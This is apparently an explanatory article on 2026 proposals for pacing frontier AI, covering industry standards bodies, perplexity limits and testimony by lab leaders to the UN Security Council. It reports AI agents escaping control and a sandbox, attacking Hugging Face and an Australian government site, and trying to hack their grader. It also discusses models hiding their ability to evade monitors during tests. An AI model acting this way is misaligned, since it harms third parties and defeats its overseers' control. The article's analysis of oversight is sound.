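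Semafor reported that the executives and leaders discussed whether the United States might run the forum. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said afterwards that the forum would let "the different democratic countries" work together on standards, which he hoped would help them keep their access to frontier models. They had reason to worry, because the US government had cut off foreign users from two of Anthropic's models the week before. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. Its members agree on standards for banks and markets, but each country has to put them into its own law.

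Altman gave a fuller version in the Financial Times on 1 July. As quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted a "US-led" forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would still set standards and analyse risks, and could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" to protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely. He replaced its earlier role as a venue for cooperation with a more concrete one, making AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

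The offer of access could give the forum some leverage. Countries can usually ignore a voluntary standard without losing anything, but under this plan they could lose access to the best AI models. That threat works only while members' models are much better than everyone else's, and Altman told the Senate in 2025 that the American lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". The offer also suits OpenAI, since countries that follow the rules would be allowed to buy from companies like it.

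International controls would also be hard to enforce. SiliconANGLE pointed out that inspectors can physically examine aircraft and nuclear plants, but outsiders can see little of what happens inside a datacentre. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments accept the executives' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and somebody can enforce them. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, was less enthusiastic about American leadership. "We still need to be very wary," he told reporters, according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026).

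### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis proposed a body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Most of the new body's money would come from industry, and its board would include independent technical experts. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that independent members should hold a majority and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

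The body would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update as models improved. Developers would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or gets around its safeguards. They would at first write the tests with the labs, and later add secret tests of their own so that developers could not train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

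This almost reverses his 2023 plan, which started with an international scientific panel and ended, perhaps, with an auditor. The new plan started with a national auditor, and he hoped shared international standards would follow. The change fits his forecast that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", which would have left too little time to build three international institutions one after another.

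The voluntary stage is the weak part of Hassabis's proposal, because companies in a hurry, which most need testing, could skip the tests. He gave no date for ending this stage and did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough.

### Where the three leaders differ

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the three men as converging on "remarkably similar prescriptions", which is fair for independent testing. The table shows that they disagreed much more about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's plan for the United States has a separate column from Altman's forum because the two would serve different purposes.

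| | Amodei and Anthropic | OpenAI's US plan | Altman's forum | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Compulsory, by licensed or qualified evaluators or a government agency | Compulsory, by CAISI, once it has the capacity | Common standards for testing | Voluntary at first, then compulsory, by an industry-funded body working with federal agencies |
| Power to block a release | Yes, for four kinds of risk, possibly through the courts | No | Access to AI depends on following the rules | Yes, in the US market, once testing is compulsory |
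| Who leads | A US agency at home, a coalition of democracies abroad | The US government | The United States, with other governments and independent experts | A US body, with international standards to follow |

The three disagreed about whether a government should be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Amodei wanted a government to have that power, and Hassabis wanted it eventually. OpenAI had explicitly asked Congress not to give it to CAISI, a month before Altman described his forum as a check on the labs. Axios also wrote that all three wanted bodies able to limit access to systems that were too dangerous, which blurs this difference. Refusing to supply a model to a country that breaks the rules does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model in a country that follows them.

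### A US-led forum or a universal body

That same summer, the UN brought all 193 member states together in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, 2026). Every member state had a seat by right, including China and small countries that will never train a frontier model. In a US-led forum, by contrast, the United States and the first members could decide who joined and on what conditions, and could withhold the technology from countries that refused those conditions.

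Starting with the smaller group has advantages. Most of the leading labs are American, so the US government can make rules for them on its own, and a few allies can agree faster than 193 states. But countries outside the group have no say in the rules and less reason to follow them. Altman wrote in the Financial Times that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece 2026). Under American leadership, citizens of other countries would have less influence over those rules than Americans.

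Amodei was the clearest about China. He wanted democracies to share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to deny both to adversaries. He supported tighter US export controls on China. Countries that were "less naturally aligned" could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. If not, the coalition would put democracies in a position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. But a coalition trying to outcompete China will find it hard to delay a powerful model for long, even when its own testers are worried.

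Altman's position was less definite. Lehane spoke of democratic countries, and OpenAI called for stronger export controls in its June plan, which suggests that the forum would exclude China, at least at first. Yet Altman's models for the forum were the IAEA, global aviation safety rules and international financial standards. China belongs to the IAEA, the UN's aviation agency and the Financial Stability Board, and the Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA. These precedents support his argument that rivals can govern a dangerous technology together, but they are poor models for a forum that excludes China.

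Hassabis wanted his rules to cover frontier models from any country, including open models. A Chinese company would have to pass the tests before deploying its model in the United States, but could still train it and release it elsewhere. He told Axios that within 18 months open models might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities, beyond the control of any government. If a Chinese developer released such a model, the American standards body could keep it off the US market, but people in other countries could still download it.

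## What does "pacing the frontier" ask for?

Two weeks after Hassabis published his plan for a standards body, more than a thousand people who work for AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI internationally. They called this "pacing the frontier". By the end of November, both Amodei and Altman had proposed limits of their own.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, without necessarily stopping it. A pacing agreement could be much milder than the six-month stop the 2023 pause letter called for. Labs might agree to wait a couple of months between finishing one model and using it to build the next, or to train up to a certain level and stay there until their safety methods caught up. A lab that reached that level early would in effect have to pause, so pacing and pausing differ partly in degree.

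### AI that builds AI

By 2026 the labs had a more specific reason to want a way to slow AI development than in 2023. Their models were doing a growing share of the work on new models. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when it becomes a loop in which each model helps build a better one. If the loop speeds up, people have less time to check each model before the next one arrives.

Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* cited a test of whether AI systems can reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the test fifteen months later. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest its tests could measure. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Wanting that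 option did not require Anthropic to stop training models, and it continued training them.

A month later, an accident at OpenAI made the worry more concrete. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, nobody had asked the agents to do this, and the attack had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and the swarm also tried to hack the system that was scoring its performance.

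The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic, and that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is a guess about how fast AI will improve, which people can reasonably doubt. The incident much more strongly supports the narrower claim that a leading lab could not reliably keep its own agents to the task it had given them. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

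### The statement of 28 July

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement came out on 28 July 2026, soon after news of the attack. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole.

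They then make a single request, that the US government support international work on the technical methods, rules and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" when AI does much of the work of developing AI.

The signatories wanted governments to prepare so that a slowdown would be possible "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also pointed out that the text contains no call for a stop or a pause.

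That wording let people with different views sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A third OpenAI employee, who signed as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

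The 2023 Statement on AI Risk brought together a similar mix of people but contained no request. The July statement is a good deal more useful because it contains a request and names the government that should act on it. It still leaves out most of what a government would need to know. The signatories do not describe the tools, name any other country that should take part, or explain what would justify using them once they exist.

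Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the text was too soft. He pointed out that the "emerging risks" it mentions could be today's security incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought the organisers were right to leave it that way because more people would sign.

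### Who signed, and whether Altman did

The number of signatures grew quickly. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August.

Nearly half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes a comparison by Andrew Trask of the number of signatories with the number of employees on LinkedIn that day:

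| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

More than 90% of each company's staff had not signed by then, but that is weak evidence that they disagreed, since the list was a day old and LinkedIn's headcounts include sales staff as well as researchers. The senior signatories are more informative. They included Amodei and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and head of safety, Saachi Jain. Meta had stayed away from the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, but this time its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed. Mowshowitz noticed hardly any signatories from xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX.

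Altman seems not to have signed. Mowshowitz's list of prominent signatories includes neither him nor Hassabis. Anthropic said in its endorsement that its chief executive had signed, but OpenAI made no such statement in its own. Still, Altman clearly supported the request. He told reporters the next day that he had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable" with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

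OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI left the timing open, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Endorsing that position in July would not prevent a company from releasing its next model in August.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further than the statement he had signed, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He wanted this to begin without waiting for an international system.

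He wanted companies to keep training models rather than halt, but to take enough time to make each one safe and have outside evaluators confirm that they had. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 researchers could study such behaviour directly, and he thought even an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger.

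That is a good answer for laboratory research. It is less convincing for government, because a legislature needs time to write a law and hire inspectors no matter how capable the models are. If the labs had paused in 2023, governments could have used the six months for that.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he did not think had to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access to its work, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
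2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check that everyone complies.

Altman and Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. In 2025, OpenAI had set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. But in a post covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, Altman and Pachocki instead described people and machines working in "tandem". They also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

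### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can judge the evaluator part of Amodei's plan soonest, because Anthropic did not have to wait for anyone else to act on it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

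Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who often critiques essays by technology executives, called the comparison misleading in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He explained that bank supervisors have an effect because a government can punish the bank. An evaluator working at Anthropic by the company's invitation can report a problem but doesn't have that power behind them. Amodei partly met this objection by asking governments to make evaluators compulsory, but Karpf is right about the difference until they do.

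METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates another limit. METR had unusually wide access for this study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

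Anthropic's reason is fair, since a report that helped rivals speed up would defeat the purpose of pacing. METR was also allowed to disclose that the removals had happened. But a rival lab that wants to know whether Anthropic is slowing down has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the grounds for them.

### Why a lab might not slow down alone

The July signatories based their request on a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by not cooperating. Axios compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example. Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. The scores in the table are invented. Higher is better, and A's score comes first.

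| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing down together.

An agreement can change this if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Racing gains a lab one point whatever the other lab does, so the expected penalty has to be more than one point. If the penalty is 3 points, inspectors need to catch more than a third of violations. If there is no penalty, catching every violation makes no difference to these scores, which illustrates Karpf's objection.

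The example is too pessimistic in one way, because real labs make this choice repeatedly. If A cheats and evaluators report it, B can start racing too, so A gains only for a while. Evaluators could be useful even without the power to punish anyone, as long as A's head start is small enough for B to catch up.

The scores may also be wrong, because they assume that a lab does best by racing while the other slows down. A lab that thought racing might destroy it along with everyone else could score that outcome 2.5 instead of 4. It would then prefer to slow down if it were confident the other would too. It would need reassurance more than a threat, and an agreement would be easier to reach. Altman and Amodei often write as if they thought this way. But even a lab with these scores would race if it expected the other to do so.

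### Have the companies slowed themselves?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the labs are already free to slow down. He is right that no law obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to train a bigger model next year. By the reasoning in the table, they race because slowing down alone would put them at a disadvantage, and a company that asks for rules is asking the government to make its rivals slow down too.

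A better reply to Sacks is that the labs may not be free to slow down together, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, also mentioned antitrust problems. But the lawmakers behind three state AI laws, who wanted much more regulation than Sacks did, also thought the companies could already do something. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which they published nine days before Amodei's essay, urged the labs to immediately agree on a verifiable pacing framework themselves.

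Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models that autumn, within days of Amodei's call to slow down. The releases did not strictly contradict his call, because he had written that pacing did not mean halting progress, and a company finishes most of the work on a model long before its release. But every release gives the other labs a reason to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei accepts that being the leading company "also accelerates the field", but he defends staying in front because a leader has more power to pull other companies towards safer practices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei admits this in a footnote, though he thinks it works less well.

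OpenAI did slow down in September. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated system meant to contain a model during training. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain, the safety chief who had signed the July statement, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

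Shelving a faulty model is good practice, but it is closer to a product recall than to pacing. OpenAI held the model back because it had failed, and a model that passed the tests could have gone out on schedule, however large an advance it was. The pause in training is closer to what the July signatories had in mind because it delayed the development of new models, but it followed an accident, and OpenAI decided on it alone.

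On 30 November, along with Amodei's second essay, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It would also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relayed Reuters' comparison of the 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wanted the law to require. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long, which is roughly what we would expect from the table, since a company will give up a little by itself and more if its rivals have to do the same.

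Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much, although share prices move for many reasons. Karpf had already noted in September that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

These delays show that Sacks was partly right. A leading lab can stop for a while and survive, and both companies have taken some action. But most of the known delays were short or followed a failure, and none committed another lab to anything.

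In his second essay, Amodei also went beyond voluntary steps. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thought AI could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely.

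### OpenAI's limits

On the same day as that essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal for pacing by thresholds. AI labs would agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They could raise this limit as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

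In 2023 OpenAI suggested a yearly limit on growth in capability but didn't explain how to measure it. The new limits depend on safeguards rather than a fixed period. That is an improvement, because the wait a model needs may be much shorter or longer than a year. The new plan also answers Altman's complaint that nobody had said what would happen after the six months proposed in the pause letter, because it lets a lab continue when it can show that doing so is safe.

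Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. They suggested that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also proposed a measure, perplexity, which OpenAI called its "closest approximation of model IQ".

The measure came from Pachocki, who had proposed industry-wide limits the week before, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Labs would commit to stay within a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores going back to GPT-3.5.

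### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gave it only 0.01, the loss is 4.61. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second and so on:

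average loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(average loss)

Suppose a model's average loss is 2.0. Its perplexity is then e^2.0, or 7.39, which means its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. A better model with a loss of 1.9 has a perplexity of e^1.9, or 6.69, which is about 9.5% lower. Any fall of 0.1 in the loss lowers perplexity by the same proportion. Because lower perplexity means better predictions, a limit on it would be a level that labs promise not to go below.

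These scores come from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code and learns from whether it succeeded.

Perplexity is useful for pacing because it is a single number and keeps registering progress after models have mastered most ordinary tests. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, still grants that it has held up remarkably well, since lower loss has gone along with better reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity skills. But a perplexity of 6.69 does not show whether a model can hack a bank or whether people can still monitor it. Altman and Brockman wanted limits relative to human abilities, so someone would have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which abilities. Pachocki himself recognised this gap and the difficulty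 of comparing scores between labs.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 set out these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

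Kaplan's most damaging objection was that pretraining loss does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have roughly the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thought that labs could easily cheat by adjusting training so that a model's loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit.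 An auditor would notice that trick at once. A change in how a lab divides text into tokens would be harder to judge, because it would alter the score even if the lab had good technical reasons for it. Larsen and his colleagues concluded that the system would need either good faith from the companies or technically skilled auditors who could examine the companies' training methods and data.

His remaining worry was that labs unable to pretrain stronger models would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that do not do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments, or practice settings, for this kind of training, and it has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. This is plausible because a model rewarded for fooling a badly designed scoring system may learn to fool scoring systems in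 general. OpenAI's agents had targeted their grader in July.

Larsen and colleagues raised another problem, which applies to most ways of slowing AI. Labs could keep discovering better training methods under the limit and save them for later. If the limit was then lifted, or one company broke it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. In the meantime, somebody might leak or steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues also wanted to restrict research on pretraining methods, which would be much more intrusive than capping a score.

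Even so, they thought a perplexity limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance. The time gained would still be useful unless the harm from the later jump outweighed the benefit of the delay, and labs could improve a flawed standard once they had one. That seems right as long as labs do not treat the limit as sufficient. Larsen and his colleagues thought it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then probably build even smarter models despite the limit.

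According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan suggested keeping loss as a measure and adding three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. A model that is good at evading monitors might also hide that ability during a test. METR had spent October studying the speedup of AI research at Anthropic, with far more access than outsiders usually get. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

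## What did the chief executives ask of the UN Security Council?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, seven weeks after the Statement on AI Risk. The 15-member Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security. This was its first meeting on AI, and Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

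Clark thought governments should not leave the development of powerful AI to a handful of competing companies. He wanted states to build their own expertise and take part in the work. He also wanted them to invest in reliable ways of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, misuse and safety flaws, since nobody had yet agreed on how to run such tests. He warned that a system that helps researchers understand biology might also help somebody make a biological weapon.

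The two requests go together well, because a government that can't test a model has to take the company's word for what it can do. But if a test shows that a model can help make a weapon, the government still has to decide whether to stop its release. Clark's speech was much more about finding out what models can do than about blocking dangerous ones.

The Council debated AI again in September 2025. According to the United Nations, one aim was to consider what role the Council might have in using AI and limiting its risks. On 2 September 2026, members discussed practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to *Aware but Unwired*, a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

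### The meeting of 23 September 2026

Three weeks later, France, the Council's president that month, convened a meeting of ministers on AI and international security. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, noted that it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman spoke in person, while Amodei and Clément Delangue appeared by video. Delangue runs Hugging Face, which agents from Altman's company, OpenAI, had broken into that July. Bengio, who had signed both of the 2023 letters, also briefed the Council, but Hassabis did not.

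Amodei and Altman spoke about both the risks and the benefits of AI at the meeting. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said people could lose control of the future to it. *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described the heads of AI firms as pleading with the UN to save the world, or at least its people. On the benefits, Altman cited OpenAI's announcement that month that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of moving fluids. Amodei described a newly discovered molecular machine that might lead to a new kind of gene editing.

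The chief executives' requests were much more modest than their warnings and had no formal standing. The Council invites outsiders to give it information, but they can't vote, so a government would have to take up each request.

### The requests

The table lists what the three chief executives asked for, mostly as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

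| Request | Asked by | Who would act | Would it bind anyone? | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International standards for measuring capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight | Altman | Governments, together | Unclear, though he wanted countries to be able to verify compliance | Who writes the standards, and what happens to a model that falls short |
| Fast, accurate reporting and classification of AI incidents | Altman | Presumably companies and governments | Unclear | What counts as an incident, and how fast is fast |
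| Secure channels for sharing threats and weaknesses | Altman | Governments, operators of critical infrastructure, technical experts | Probably not | Which governments get access |
| Agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | All countries | Yes, if they put it in a treaty or in law | Who would detect a violation |
| Ways to evaluate models and verify commitments | Amodei | States | It would check commitments made elsewhere | How much access a company or country must give |
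| Common tests for misuse and loss of control, with notification of serious incidents | Amodei | Presumably governments, with developers | Unclear | Who runs the tests, and who receives the notifications |
| Compulsory sharing of full agent traces | Delangue | AI companies | Yes | Who would compel them, and who would see the traces |
| More use of open-source AI | Delangue | Companies and governments | No | What to do about open models that are dangerous |

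### Common tests

Altman wanted common standards so that countries could compare evidence and check whether developers complied, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). For example, American testers might find that a model gives no useful help with making a virus more dangerous, while British testers find that it does. The two teams may have asked different questions, or one may have tried harder to get round the model's safeguards. Without an agreed method, neither government can tell whether the other has made a mistake.

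Amodei asked for much the same thing but named the risks the tests should cover, misuse and loss of control. That is a more useful starting point, because "measuring capabilities" could mean almost anything from bar exams to hacking. Clark, who works for Amodei, had asked for reliable tests three years earlier, and it's a little discouraging that Amodei still needed to ask for them.

Altman added that the standards should not protect established companies and should suit developers of both open and closed models. He was right to raise this, since OpenAI can afford extensive testing more easily than a small competitor can. But it is hard to treat open and closed models alike, because OpenAI can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers if testers find a dangerous ability after release, while a developer that has let people download its model can't get the copies back. A fair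 standard might therefore have to be stricter for open models before release. Their developers would surely say this protects OpenAI.

Altman also described a much stricter rule. He told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train models without a strong case that the models would stay under human control. Taken literally, the first part would stop all frontier development, because nobody can show that the risk from a new model is zero, so he presumably meant the second. Even that would go well beyond testing finished models, since a company would have to make its case before training. But Altman offered it as a principle for companies and did not ask the Council to have anyone judge whether a company's case was strong enough.

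### Reporting incidents

All three executives wanted people to learn about AI incidents sooner. That same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The public learned of the intrusion three months after it happened. If someone had noticed it in time, a good reporting system might have warned other governments over the summer.

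Any such system needs a definition of an incident, which Bengio also asked for. Amodei limited his notification system to incidents significant to global security. That would keep governments from receiving too many reports, but somebody has to decide which incidents are significant, and this may not be obvious early on. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. If none of them did serious damage, they might not count as significant, but they are probably still worth reporting because a near miss can reveal the same fault as a disaster.

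The executives disagreed about who should see the details. Altman wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and the operators of infrastructure such as power grids. Delangue wanted to require companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, with the wider community. In one large attack, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, and a short summary from the company responsible could easily leave out the ones that mattered.

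Delangue's proposal would make it harder for a company to play down what its agents had done. It would also show attackers how a successful attack worked, which could help them at least until everyone had fixed the weaknesses it used. Altman's channels avoid that problem, but outside researchers and small companies might never hear what happened. A compromise would be to share a trace privately first and publish it once defenders have had time to act, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

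Delangue was most worried about an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. This is decent evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence for spreading open models widely, because attackers can use less restricted models too.

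Delangue also had a business interest in the answer. Hugging Face distributes open models and was in a deal to be acquired by the chip maker Nvidia, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). He also disagreed with the other two about tone, warning that science-fiction imagery and fear should not drive decisions about AI.

### Biological weapons and verification

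Amodei wanted to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Countries probably would support this ban, because most already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and forbids its members to develop these weapons by any method. In 2004 the Security Council also passed resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws against terrorists and other non-state groups making or acquiring them. These laws apply whether or not someone uses AI to make the weapon.

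A new agreement would therefore add little if it only repeated the ban. None of the existing agreements was written with AI developers in mind, so a new one could add more by, for example, requiring each country to make developers test whether their models help with biological weapons and block that help. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Amodei called AI the top global security issue. By that standard, a promise not to do something already illegal would be a small first step.

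The convention's history may also explain why Amodei asked for verification. It has no inspectors, so countries have had to trust one another's promises, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

Amodei wanted states to be able to assess what frontier models can do and verify that others are keeping their commitments. A government could assess a model by testing it for a few weeks, if the developer gave it access. But to verify that a rival country isn't secretly training a forbidden model, the government would need to know about models that nobody has shown it, which could require most of the intrusive access that governments refused to give for biology.

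### Less than an inspectorate

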